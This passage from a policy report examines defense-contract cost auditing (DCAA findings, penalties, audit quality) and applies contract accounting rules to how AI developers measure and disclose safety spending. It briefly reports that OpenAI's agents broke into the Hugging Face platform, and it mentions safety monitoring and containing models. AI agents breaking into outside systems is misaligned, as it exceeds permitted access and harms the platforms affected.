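Most of these findings come from reports that DCAA issued in earlier years, so dividing the sustained amount by the exceptions reported in 2024 would not give a meaningful rate. The total also includes an estimated $3.3 billion of exceptions for business systems and CAS compliance, of which DCAA estimates $1.7 billion was sustained. Excluding these estimates hardly changes the overall share sustained, which is about 48 percent without them.

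The low share for incurred costs is harder to explain. HKA notes that it was low in earlier years too. In fiscal year 2025 it rose to 42.6 percent, according to Reynolds. This 11-point rise in one year probably has more to do with which cases closed than with the quality of audits. If officers had waited until the next year to decide a single rejected finding of $1 billion, the 2024 share would have been about 47 percent.

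One explanation is that many findings are weak. Auditors may question a cost because a document is missing, and the contractor may find the document later. Auditors may also rely on a reading of the standards that judges reject. The government spent years in litigation and lost after contracting officers followed the auditors' view of Sikorsky's overhead, and again after they refused ATK's research charges.

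The other explanation is that contracting officers give in too easily. They depend on the contractor to deliver the weapon, and a long dispute over overhead can damage that relationship. The figures partly fit this explanation, since officers sustain far more questioned costs when they are still negotiating a price and can simply refuse to pay than when they must ask for money back. But an auditor's doubt about an estimate is also easier to accept than a claim that a past payment was wrong, so the difference doesn't prove that officers give in too easily.

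In a 2021 evaluation of audit findings at two of the largest contractors, the DoD Inspector General found that officers had in a number of cases rejected questioned costs without adequately documenting or explaining why. Those decisions may still have been correct, but nobody can check them without an explanation. The Inspector General also criticized private firms' audits in 2025, but for work that may miss overcharges, so that criticism does not show that auditors question legitimate costs. The department could test this better by publishing the reason for each rejected finding, such as a late document, a legal disagreement or a compromise to avoid a lawsuit.

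### Withheld payments and penalties

Contracting officers can also press a contractor before anyone has settled how much it owes. Under the Defense Department's standard clause on business systems, an officer who finds a serious weakness in the radar plant's accounting system, for example, can withhold 5 percent of the plant's payments until the plant fixes it. On a yearly bill of $78.2 million, that is $3.9 million. The limit rises to 10 percent if several systems are deficient. The officer doesn't have to prove that the plant overcharged anyone, and the plant gets the money back after it fixes the system.

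The clause generally applies only to contracts covered by the standards, so the $35 million threshold also narrows its reach. The September 2026 memorandum's limit on discretionary reviews narrows it further.

Penalties apply to "expressly unallowable" costs, which are costs that a rule plainly names as unallowable, such as entertainment. Suppose the radar plant leaves $200,000 of football tickets in its general and administrative pool and bills the Air Force for its 46 percent share, or $92,000. The plant loses the $92,000 and pays a penalty of the same amount, with interest. If the government had already told the plant that the tickets were unallowable, the penalty would double to $184,000. A contractor can normally avoid the penalty by withdrawing the cost before the audit begins, which helps explain why companies delete billions of dollars from their submissions. A dispute over whether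 labor or machine hours is the better base carries no such penalty, because no rule plainly names the disputed cost as unallowable.

### The False Claims Act

A finding becomes a fraud case when the contractor knew its bill was false. Under the False Claims Act, knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the truth or recklessly disregarding it. The contractor owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, so if the radar plant had knowingly overcharged the Air Force by $7 million, it could owe over $21 million. Most defendants settle for less, as Booz Allen did when it paid 1.8 times the restitution.

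Knowledge is difficult to prove when the rules leave room for judgment, because a contractor can usually find an accountant or lawyer who will defend its choice of pool. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed when it made the claim, so a defense its lawyers thought of later is not enough. An internal email warning that a pool is wrong can therefore be stronger evidence of knowledge than the pool itself.

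Employees often have such emails, which is one reason the act lets them sue. A whistleblower files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department joins and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. These suits can expose the false time sheets that auditors tend to miss, because the engineer who filled one in knows it is false, and coworkers may know too.

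The act also covers contractors that the standards do not, because it applies to any false claim for federal money, with no $35 million threshold and no exemption for commercial products or nontraditional contractors. But without a rule on how to allocate costs, prosecutors have a harder time showing that a particular allocation was false. They would have to rely on the contract's terms or on what the company told the government about its methods.

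### The October 2026 statement

In October 2026, the Defense Department stated that contractors may keep their savings on fixed-price work and that a high margin is not by itself a sign of waste. ExecutiveGov reports that the statement will inform enforcement priorities but does not override any law or dictate auditors' findings. The False Claims Act, remedies for defective pricing, price adjustments under the standards, and incurred cost audits remain in place.

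The statement encourages investment, because a company that buys a robot to cut labor costs can expect to keep the savings until the next contract. The department will take earlier efficiencies into account when it prices later production lots, and suggests sharing profits with contractors on long sole-source programs.

But recorded costs on a fixed-price contract can fall because the contractor changes how it allocates them. The recorded cost of the Army's antennas fell by $4 million when the plant changed its allocation base, with no gain in efficiency. An auditor can distinguish such a change from a real saving only by recalculating the costs under the old method. Once the Board puts section 1806 into its rules, a contractor will have less reason to do that calculation for firm fixed-price work, and the next price negotiation may start from a cost that fell only because the plant charged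 more to the Air Force.

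## What the system achieves and what it costs

DCAA reported net savings of $5.1 billion in fiscal year 2024, or $7.20 for every dollar it spent. For 2025, Reynolds gives $5.3 billion and $7.50. A third of the 2024 savings are estimates, and the savings ratio leaves out what audits cost the contractors.

### The return on an audit

DCAA calculates its return by dividing net savings by its yearly funding. Net savings come mainly from audit findings that contracting officers have accepted. DCAA splits its funding among types of audit according to the hours its auditors spend on each.

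| Type of audit, fiscal year 2024 | Net savings ($ million) | DCAA's cost ($ million) | Savings per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed prices | 1,991 | 170 | 11.7 |
| Business systems, CAS compliance and defective pricing | 2,004 | 177 | 11.3 |
| Incurred costs | 853 | 241 | 3.5 |
| Claims and terminated contracts | 247 | 121 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **5,095** | **709** | **7.2** |

The 2024 total includes $1.7 billion for the estimated effect of correcting faulty business systems and breaches of the standards. Without that amount, the return on audits of systems, CAS compliance and defective pricing falls from $11.30 per dollar to about $1.70, and the overall return falls to about $4.80. HKA reports that DCAA saved $3.5 billion in 2023, and *Key takeaways from DCAA's FY 2023 Report to Congress*, a summary by the software vendor Unanet, puts that year's return at $5.10 per dollar. The increase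 in 2024 therefore came from the estimates.

An estimated saving can still be real. If the radar plant stops allocating all its overhead by machine hours, the Air Force pays $7 million a year less. But nobody refunds that sum or takes it off a particular invoice, so an outsider cannot check the estimate against a payment.

The return on incurred cost audits also varies a good deal from year to year. GAO found that DCAA's own auditors returned $1.27 per dollar on these audits in fiscal year 2020 and $4.27 in 2023. By DCAA's later figures, the return was $3.50 in 2024 and $1.80 in 2025, while audits of proposed prices returned $16.20 in 2025. The return varies partly because DCAA counts a saving only when the contracting officer acts, often years after the audit, and sets it against the current year's costs.

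DCAA itself does not always distinguish savings from the amounts its auditors question. A page on its website gives "net savings" of $18.8 billion for 2025, which matches the year's audit exceptions, the term for those questioned amounts. Dividing that figure by the year's funding would give a return of more than $26 per dollar.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the audit. Suppose the radar plant proposes a price of $100 million for a new contract. Auditors question $8 million, the contracting officer agrees with them on $5 million of that, and the two sides settle on $95 million. If the officer could have negotiated the price down by $3 million without the audit, the audit saved only $2 million. If the plant had also added $2 million to its proposal because it expected auditors to cut something, the audit saved nothing.

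DCAA's figures can also understate the savings from audits. A plant that expects an audit may propose $95 million at the start, and the figures will then show no saving. Nobody can tell from the published totals which effect is larger.

The ratio is also an average, so it is a poor guide to what an additional audit would be worth. DCAA chooses its audits by risk, so the next contractor on its list is probably less likely to have overcharged than those it has already audited. DCAA's *Management Discussion and Analysis* states that the agency has no specific goals for savings or return on investment. That is sensible, because a target would reward auditors for questioning sound costs.

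Most of this evidence concerns audits, not the Cost Accounting Standards. An auditor doesn't need the standards to find that a supplier's quote was lower than the plant claimed. Only the CAS compliance audits test the standards directly. DCAA reports those audits in the same row as business systems and defective pricing, and most of the savings in that row are estimates.

### Costs that contractors withdraw

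The ratio leaves out the $4.2 billion that contractors deleted from their cost submissions in fiscal year 2024, an average of $3.4 million per affected submission. If DCAA counted all of it as savings from incurred cost audits, the return on those audits would rise from $3.50 to about $21 per dollar. DCAA's fact sheet *Who we are* lists the $3.8 billion deleted in 2025 as additional savings under the heading of deterrence.

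The deletions that followed an auditor's question do not belong there, and DCAA does not publish how much of the total they make up. The government would not have paid the whole amount either. When the radar plant removes its football tickets, for example, the Air Force saves only its share of their cost.

Deletions made before an audit are better evidence of deterrence, since the contractor gave up money that nobody had yet questioned. It may have done so to avoid the penalty on expressly unallowable costs, which matters only because an audit might follow. But the prospect of an audit had not kept these costs out of the submission. If it had, the accountant would have excluded the tickets and there would be no deletion to count. The $4.2 billion therefore overstates how far deterrence leads contractors to withdraw costs, and it leaves out costs that they never submitted because they expected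 an audit.

DCAA should be able to test the effect of making audits certain. When it raised the threshold for compulsory yearly audits in 2020, high-risk contractors between the old and new thresholds could still be audited but were no longer certain to be. If their deletions then fell relative to those of larger contractors, the difference would be a fair measure of that effect.

According to *Reorganized and Refocused*, a guide from the accounting firm GRF, DCAA will perform some CAS audits primarily on request rather than on its own initiative, so contractors may soon have less reason to worry about those audits.

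### Audits that tested too little

The value of a possible audit also depends on how well the auditor does the work. In the 2000s, DCAA employees reported through GAO's fraud hotline that supervisors were changing their conclusions. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008) covered 14 audits from two offices in California, along with price audits at a third. The investigators interviewed more than 50 people and substantiated the complaints in all 13 cases they opened. The working papers did not support the final opinion in any of the 14 audits.

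At one of the five largest contractors, DCAA had agreed in advance which cost estimates it would examine, and it let the company correct them over several reviews, but they still failed. After the company objected, a manager replaced the supervisor and threatened the senior auditor with personnel action unless he changed his draft opinion. The final report called the estimating system adequate.

In another case, a Department of Energy official asked whether a contractor complied with CAS 403, the standard on headquarters costs. The draft report listed four deficiencies. A supervisor told an employee to write a clean report in one day, using stock language and without reading the existing working papers. GAO thought she was right to drop two of the deficiencies, though she did not properly document why. She referred the other two to an office that had no authority to audit the company's headquarters.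 In September 2007, DCAA reported that the contractor had violated CAS 403 during the same period.

At the third office, two supervisors approved 62 audits of proposed prices without reviewing the working papers before the reports went out. The reports supported negotiations worth more than $6.4 billion, and trainees without proper supervision had worked on 18 of the audits.

DCAA acknowledged shortcomings in some audits but disputed the "totality" of the findings. It had a point about at least one of them. Its reviewers concluded that a suspected $3.5 million overbilling that supervisors had removed from another report came from a flawed audit procedure. GAO showed that the audit opinions lacked support, but it did not repeat the audits, so it did not establish how much the contractors had overcharged.

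GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) then examined 69 assignments that seven offices across the country had completed in fiscal years 2004 to 2006. It found serious deficiencies in 65 and lesser faults in the other four.

The most common problem was that auditors tested too little to support their opinions, which happened in 33 of 37 audits of contractors' internal controls. They often checked two, three or five transactions, although the federal government's financial audit manual calls for at least 45. One auditor skipped detailed tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it." Others spent 530 hours auditing a billing system that a research grantee did not have, and reported that its controls were adequate.

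DCAA auditors found eight significant deficiencies in the accounting system of an Iraq reconstruction contractor. After the company objected, the auditors dropped five and reduced the other three to suggestions, without doing any new work. Supervisors had staff delete some documents, create others and, in one instance, copy a former supervisor's signature. The supervisor who approved the altered documents later became the quality assurance manager for DCAA's western region.

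GAO had chosen offices that mostly gave favorable opinions, so 65 out of 69 is not a rate for the whole agency, but DCAA's own reviews suggest that the trouble was widespread. Its reviewers checked 40 offices for fiscal years 2007 and 2008 and found two or more audits with multiple serious faults at 19 of them, but failed only one office. The Defense Department's Inspector General had also given DCAA's quality controls a clean opinion for 2006.

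DCAA withdrew 80 audit reports as a result of the two GAO inquiries. Each unsupported favorable opinion on a contractor's accounting system also weakened later audits, because such opinions lead auditors to treat the contractor as low-risk and test less. DCAA's savings figures for those years would also have left out any valid findings that supervisors suppressed.

GAO traced the failures to pressure to produce audits. DCAA performed 30,000 to 40,000 audits a year with 3,000 to 4,000 auditors, or about ten each. Auditors said their budgets allowed too few hours for proper testing, and some worked on their own time to stay within budget. At two of the California offices, managers tried to stop staff from talking to GAO's investigators. For comparison, in fiscal year 2024 DCAA's 3,469 auditors issued 2,465 audit reports and 7,629 memorandums, or about three documents each.

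### The backlog

DCAA had responded to its workload by doing many audits superficially, and it still fell behind. At the end of fiscal year 2011, its backlog of incurred cost audits covered hundreds of billions of dollars in unsettled costs. The backlog kept the department from closing those contracts, delayed the recovery of overpayments, and left DCAA with fewer people for other audits.

DCAA reduced its backlog mainly by auditing only a sample of low-risk submissions, but it also combined several years of a contractor's costs in one audit. It missed its goal of clearing the backlog by 2016 and needed two more years. Congress barred DCAA from auditing incurred costs for civilian agencies until the agency had dealt with its older defense audits.

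Sampling also freed auditors for other work. DCAA completed fewer than 300 audits of business systems, CAS compliance and defective pricing in each of fiscal years 2018 and 2019, and 650 in 2022, while its auditor workforce shrank from 4,148 in 2018 to 3,504 in 2023. But sampling reduced scrutiny of smaller contractors. Nobody has measured the overcharges in the submissions that DCAA now closes with a memorandum, so it is unclear whether the change was worthwhile.

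The private accountants' results are weak evidence. Their audits, mostly of lower-risk contractors, returned between 4 and 83 cents for each dollar spent from 2020 to 2023, so by this measure they lost money every year. Either those contractors make few errors or the private firms missed them. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the Inspector General has criticized the firms' work. GAO closed its recommendation on the program after DCAA sent Congress an analysis in March 2026.

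### Costs that move without a false charge

Audits compare a contractor's charges with the rules, so they can miss a contractor that arranges its work to suit the rules. One example is the radar plant, which allocates its $20 million of assembly overhead by labor.

Suppose an outside supplier offers to take over half of the assembly work on the airline's panels for $17 million. The plant's own workers do this work for $15 million. The plant would still need its building and supervisors, so its overhead would stay at $20 million, and accepting the offer would waste $2 million.

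But the airline's share of the assembly labor would shrink, as it did when robots took over the same work, and the Air Force would pay $8 million of the overhead instead of $5 million. The plant would gain $3 million from the Air Force and lose $2 million to the supplier, leaving it $1 million better off.

| Effect of using the supplier ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|
| Plant's total costs | +2 |
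| Overhead charged to the Air Force | +3 |
| Plant's profit | +1 |

These figures leave out the smaller effect on general and administrative expense. Every time sheet would be accurate, and the plant would not have changed its accounting practice. An auditor could argue that labor is no longer a suitable base for allocating the pool's costs, but would have to show a breach of CAS 418, which proved difficult in the Sikorsky case.

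DCAA's exceptions and savings therefore cannot show whether contractors still shift costs to the government. A better test would compare the same company's decisions on government and commercial work, such as whether it buys more from outside suppliers where doing so raises the government's share of overhead. A single decision would prove little, because the company might also have good reasons to use a supplier, such as a shortage of skilled workers.

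### The cost of complying

DCAA told GAO that it does not track what contractors spend on incurred cost audits. The only cost in DCAA's ratio is its own budget, so the ratio also excludes spending on the contracting officers who settle the findings and the courts that hear the disputes.

The government also pays part of the contractor's compliance costs. If the radar plant employs five accountants at $150,000 each to prepare submissions and answer auditors, their $750,000 goes into the general expense pool, and the Air Force pays about $345,000 of it. The airline's contract bears the rest, which gives a company that sells mainly to private customers a reason to avoid cost-based defense work.

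In 2024, audits of proposed prices took 96 days on average, incurred cost audits took 204, and audits of systems, CAS compliance or defective pricing took 291. A price audit normally comes before the contract, so part of that time can delay the weapon itself. DCAA says a shorter program for incurred cost audits cut about two months from the audits in its pilot.

We have no figure for contractors' costs, but we can ask how large they would have to be to cancel the savings. GAO reports that the Defense Department committed about $456 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2023.

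| What counts as savings in 2024 | Savings after DCAA's own cost ($ billion) | Share of $456 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Net savings without estimates | 2.7 | 0.6% |
| All reported net savings | 4.4 | 1.0% |
| All net savings and all deleted costs | 8.6 | 1.9% |

By DCAA's own count, the government loses money if the rules and audits raise the price of defense contracts by more than about 1 percent on average. Critics therefore need to show only a small increase, but this threshold is rough. Many of those contracts are for commercial products or competed fixed-price work and bear little of the burden. If all of the burden fell on half of the dollars, the break-even premium on that half would be about 2 percent. The table also leaves out the value of errors that contractors avoid because they might be audited, and companies would keep many of the same payroll and purchasing records without the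 rules.

Industry has complained about the compliance burden for decades but did not quantify it in the 2026 debates over the thresholds and wider cost disclosure. Its complaints about particular tasks, such as calculating cost impacts, are more convincing.

The standards themselves cost less than the whole system. Without them, a contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract would normally still have to divide its overhead, exclude unallowable costs and submit a yearly claim under the purchasing rules. It would save the work of preparing a Disclosure Statement, calculating cost impacts and, in some plants, keeping extra cost pools. A fair test would compare those costs with the overcharges that only the standards prevent, but neither side has measured either one.

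The strongest argument for the rules is that the government has no alternative to them when it has only one supplier. Competed fixed-price contracts and commercial purchases are already largely exempt, so much of the remaining money is in contracts where the government has no competing offer to help it judge what the work should cost. Audits of proposed prices are the most important audits in these negotiations, and they also have the highest reported return. That return supports giving auditors access to a sole supplier's costs. It also supports rules on how the supplier allocates those costs, to the extent that the price depends on the allocation.

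The Defense Department could use the 2026 narrowing of coverage to measure the burden of the standards by comparing contractors that have left them with similar ones that remain. It could check whether the former group's overhead rates fall, whether more of that group's shared costs move to the government, and whether new companies bid. It would need to record the rates now, because contractors no longer covered will have less reason to calculate them the old way.

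## Defining and allocating an AI developer's safety expenditure

A contractor that is no longer subject to the Cost Accounting Standards has much more freedom in how it divides shared costs. AI developers already have that freedom when they report their safety spending. They decide what counts as safety spending, what total to compare it with, and how to treat work that also makes their models more capable, and no contract requires them to document these choices.

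### What developers have claimed

The best-known claim comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

OpenAI promised a percentage of the computing it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount, so the promise shrinks relative to the company as the company grows. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then and used 50, 100, 250 and 600 units in the next four years. Keeping the promise would take 20 units, or 2 percent of the 1,000 units used. A reader who understood the promise as a fifth of all computing would expect 200.

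Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20 percent. Managers set computing budgets every quarter and routinely turned down the team's requests for more in between. According to one source, nobody had told the team how to calculate the share. The promise could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

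In July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. Their letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI said it would honor the pledge. NDTV reported this as a promise to devote 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

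The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI, which said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the promise was about aligning superintelligent systems, meaning making them do what people intend. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could keep much of its promise with computing it would have used anyway. And if OpenAI may leave most of the computing until the fourth year, nobody can prove a breach before July 2027.

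Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly report how they allocate computing. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that, by Anthropic's own measurement, about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, and that the share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had counted work as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the week to July 13–20 and gives alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of safety work.

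These figures are easy to misreport. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring." That wording changes both the numerator and the denominator, since Anthropic counted more than monitoring and left out the computing that serves customers. It also presents two separate figures as a range. Anthropic's 6 percent is safety's share of all research computing, and its 12 percent is safety's share of the part used for research by AI. If both figures are right, research by AI used at most half of the research computing, and the remaining research devoted less than 6 percent to safety.

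A week is also a short accounting period, since contractors normally use a full year. A developer probably does more safety testing shortly before it releases a model, so one week can be a poor guide to the year.

Another 20 percent figure, with a different meaning, appeared in August 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced tighter safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported how much computing the new monitoring adds. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent is added to the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it) and varies with the workload. It is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers,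 although Xataka's own headline refers to 20 percent of companies' resources. If a developer spends $300 million on monitored inference and $700 million on other computing, the monitoring adds $60 million, or 5.7 percent of the new total.

| Claim | What counts as safety | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Aligning superintelligent AI | Computing secured by July 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2024: at least 20% | Safety work across the company | Computing secured by July 2023 |
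| Anthropic, 2026: 6% | Alignment, interpretability, evaluation and similar work | Research computing in one week |
| OpenAI, 2026: about 20% | Monitoring its models | The inference it monitors |

None of these figures includes pay or money for outside researchers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges computing is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on people. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on research computing and $400 million on research staff, and devotes 5 percent of the computing budget and 15 percent of the staff budget to safety. Its safety spending is $110 million, or 7.9 percent of the total. It could honestly report 5, 15 or 7.9 percent, depending on whether it counted computing, staff or both.

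Ordinary financial statements need not show how much an AI developer spends on safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in October that Anthropic had filed the registration document a company needs before it sells shares to the public. Its investors will get accounts prepared under GAAP, which requires a total for research and development but no breakdown by purpose.

### A disclosure statement for safety spending

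The plan closest to contract cost accounting is probably Dean and Larsen's, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every computing job with its owner, chips, code and data. It would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, estimate how much computing stood idle, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen want outsiders to be able to verify that companies are slowing down, so the plan covers only computing and concentrates on capability work.

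A statement of safety expenditure also has to cover staff and grants. The sample below is this report's own adaptation of the contractors' Disclosure Statement, and no company or government has adopted it.

| Item | A developer's answer |
|---|---|
| Period and scope | The calendar year; all computing the group owns or rents |
| Measurement | Computing at its cost to the company, by type of chip; pay according to monthly time records; grants at their cost to the company |
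| Safety work | Alignment research; interpretability; tests for dangerous abilities; containing and monitoring models during research |
| Capability work | Training more capable models; experiments to improve algorithms and data |
| Neither | Serving customers; product features that do not make models more capable |
| Shared work | Training that makes a model both safer and more useful; tests that both kinds of project use; data storage |
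| Division of shared work | In proportion to the direct cost of safety and capability projects |
| Excluded | Lobbying, publicity, legal defense, general network security, idle machines |

The company could publish the statement with its other reports. Anthropic plans to publish its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) annually. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work."

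The category "neither" prevents the common mistake of counting all non-capability research as safety research. Research that barely improves a model's capabilities may just as well be work on a product feature, so the non-capability share is only an upper limit on safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent of all computing, other research 4 percent, and the classifiers that screen for misuse another 4 percent. Someone looking for a safety share could wrongly quote 4 percent of all computing, 8 percent with the classifiers, or 6 percent of research computing.

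Safety's measured share of computing also depends on the unit. If safety researchers get 100,000 hours on old chips and capability researchers get 900,000 hours on new chips that do four times as much work per hour, safety has 10 percent of the hours but only 2.7 percent of the computing. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios. Grants need a similar rule, because a developer that gives a university $10 million of computing at list price may be giving up only $4 million.

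Security costs need the same kind of distinction that the CAS Board drew between a plant's two groups of firefighters. General network security protects the whole company, including its trade secrets, so its cost doesn't count as safety spending. A sealed environment that the company builds to keep its own models from reaching the internet has a different purpose, and its cost can count if the statement describes it separately.

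The consistency rules would be easier to apply to AI developers. CAS 401 would treat a pledge as an estimate, so the developer would have to report its actual spending using the same method as the pledge. OpenAI would have had to explain in July 2023 how it would count the 20 percent. Under CAS 402, a developer that counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests as safety work in 2027 could not count the same training as product development in 2028. It also could not classify the training differently depending on which team ran it, or report it to regulators as safety and to investors as product development.

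### From 4 to 24 percent

Suppose a developer spends $1,000 million on research computing, of which $40 million goes to work that serves only safety, $760 million to work that serves only capability, and $200 million to work that serves both.

| Treatment of the shared $200 million | Safety spending ($ million) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of it as safety | 40 | 4% |
| Split it by direct cost | 50 | 5% |
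| Count all of it as safety | 240 | 24% |

In the second row, safety accounts for $40 million of the $800 million in single-purpose spending, or 5 percent, so it receives 5 percent of the shared work, which is $10 million. The computing bills are the same in every row. A developer that had promised 20 percent would meet that target under the last method and fall far short under the other two.

If the shared work is split in proportion to the single-purpose projects, safety's share of the total always equals its share of those projects, however large the shared work is. If the shared work tripled to $600 million, the answer would still be 5 percent. This method is reasonable for data storage, where large projects cause most of the cost. It is arbitrary for training that makes a model both safer and more useful, because the causal test that contractors apply cannot divide hours that produce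 both results.

The method also increases the reward for mislabeling work. If the developer relabels $40 million of capability work as safety work, $10 million of the shared pool moves with it, and reported safety spending doubles from $50 million to $100 million. A false time sheet shifts overhead in the same way.

Anthropic's method resembles the first row, but it may count more work as safety. Soni reports only that the company put work that advanced both aims *equally* under capability. Suppose $50 million of the shared work mainly serves safety and has some side benefit for capability. If the developer counts that $50 million as safety, the safety share is 9 percent. Dean and Larsen would keep the share at 4 percent, because they class any work with a positive effect on capability as capability work.

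Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather class harmless work as capability than overlook work that speeds up AI. They note that classing everything a company does as capability would be simple and impossible to evade, but they reject this because they think companies should be free to use their remaining computing for safety. Their approach suits a limit on capability work, but as a measure of safety spending it gives a developer full credit for a separate team that studies an old model and no credit for building safety into its main training runs.

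Contract accounting could make the claim much larger, because it allows a cost to be divided among the activities that benefit from it. Safety research benefits from training runs because it needs models to study. Suppose the $760 million of capability work includes a $300 million training run, and safety research accounts for 10 percent of the later use of the resulting model. By the reasoning that the CAS Board applied to a shared flight, the developer could allocate $30 million of the run's cost to safety. Safety's share in the first row would then rise from 4 to 7 percent without any additional safety work.

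CAS 405's test for directly associated costs suits this case better. The developer would have trained the model even if it did no safety research, so none of the training run's cost should count as safety spending. The test is harder to apply to the $200 million of shared work, since someone would have to estimate how much less the company would have spent if it had cared only about capability.

### Restating a change of method

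Suppose the developer splits the cost of shared work in proportion to direct cost and reports that 5 percent of its research computing spending went to safety. The next year it spends $1,200 million on research computing, of which $36 million is for safety alone, $924 million for capability alone and $240 million for work that serves both. It now counts all the shared work as safety and reports 23 percent.

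| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split shared work by direct cost | 5% ($50 million) | 3.75% ($45 million) |
| Count all shared work as safety | 24% ($240 million) | 23% ($276 million) |

The developer's safety share fell under either method when the same method is used for both years. It seems to have more than quadrupled because the developer's two announcements give the top left and bottom right figures, which use different methods. Reported spending rose by $226 million because the change of method added $231 million, while spending measured by the old method fell by $5 million.

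A rule against this could borrow from the contract system. Like a contractor, an AI developer could describe a voluntary change in advance and mark it in an amended statement. It could also publish earlier years' figures under both the old and new methods. If its old records are not detailed enough for that, it could use both methods for a year before switching. Restating the figures would be the only remedy, since there is no overcharge to recover.

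Adding a new kind of work does not change a developer's accounting method. In 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all inference by its Astra model, according to Xataka. If OpenAI counted that monitoring as safety spending, the resulting increase would be real, just as a contractor's first test laboratory is a new cost. But if a developer moved the cost of an existing filter against customer misuse from customer service to safety, the increase would come only from the change in accounting.

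### Safety as a purpose

These rules all assume that someone can tell safety work from other work, and the comparison with defense contracts is weakest here. An auditor can check a charge to the Air Force against the terms of a contract that the Air Force signed. But whether work counts as safety work depends on the reason for doing it, and two teams can run the same experiment for different reasons.

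The cost of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers, is hard to allocate. OpenAI listed it in 2023 among its techniques for aligning AI. The technique also makes a chatbot more helpful and pleasant to use, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for it. Even a researcher's honest account of her purpose would not show how much of the cost to attribute to safety.

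A developer's own research has no customer contract like those in the Newport News and ATK cases, so an auditor has only the project's title, the researchers' explanations and the eventual results. The company can change the title, and the results may suggest a different purpose from the one the project began with. For example, a search for deception inside a model may end with a faster way to train it.

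The developer also has no equivalent of the Air Force, which has a reason to object when the radar plant overcharges it because it loses money, and which sends auditors. If the developer overstates its safety spending, it understates its capability spending by the same amount, and no one is charged more.

Both plans for limiting capability work instead classify work by its likely effects, which are easier to argue about with evidence. Training a larger model will almost certainly improve capabilities, while studying whether an old model hides its reasoning probably will not. But someone still has to predict the effect when the work takes place, and Westover and Sheffield concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

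A developer could test whether reasonable experts would mostly apply its definition of safety spending in the same way. Two reviewers could independently classify the same projects, and the company could publish how much spending they disagreed about. If one reviewer counted $40 million of $1,000 million in spending as safety and the other counted $100 million, the company could honestly claim only that safety made up 4 to 10 percent. A wide range would show that the definition needs work before anyone audits against it.

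### Anchors outside the accounts

A developer could register a safety project with an outside body before spending money on it, stating the question, the method, the budget and any expected use in products. This would prevent the developer from rewriting the project's description later, as Newport News did with its tanker project. OpenAI reassessed its computing allocations every quarter, according to Kahn. A company with such reviews could register projects at each one and report at the next how much computing each project received. Had OpenAI done this for its alignment team, outsiders would have learned of the shortfall without relying on anonymous sources.

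Registration only records what the company said in advance, so a developer could still describe an ordinary capability project as safety work. Developers would also need to be able to add small, unplanned experiments, and a size threshold for registration would help with that. Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little computing as negligible, so a developer might register only projects above $1 million and report the rest as one sum. For safety research that relies mainly on people, the threshold would have to include pay.

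Defining safety spending as the cost of work that a safety framework requires is closer to relying on a contract, because an auditor can check whether a written requirement called for a particular cost. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research environments cut off from the live internet, monitoring across most uses of the company's frontier models, and safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before its public release.

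But the old dispute over what a contract "required" would recur. A demand for a safety review clearly covers the reviewers' time, but it may or may not cover six months of research into a better test that the reviewers need to reach a decision. The Virginia court's reading would include that research, while the Federal Circuit's would include it only if the framework specifically required it. The Federal Circuit's narrower reading is better here because developers gain from a higher safety figure and write their own frameworks, so they could otherwise count almost any research by adding a general duty.

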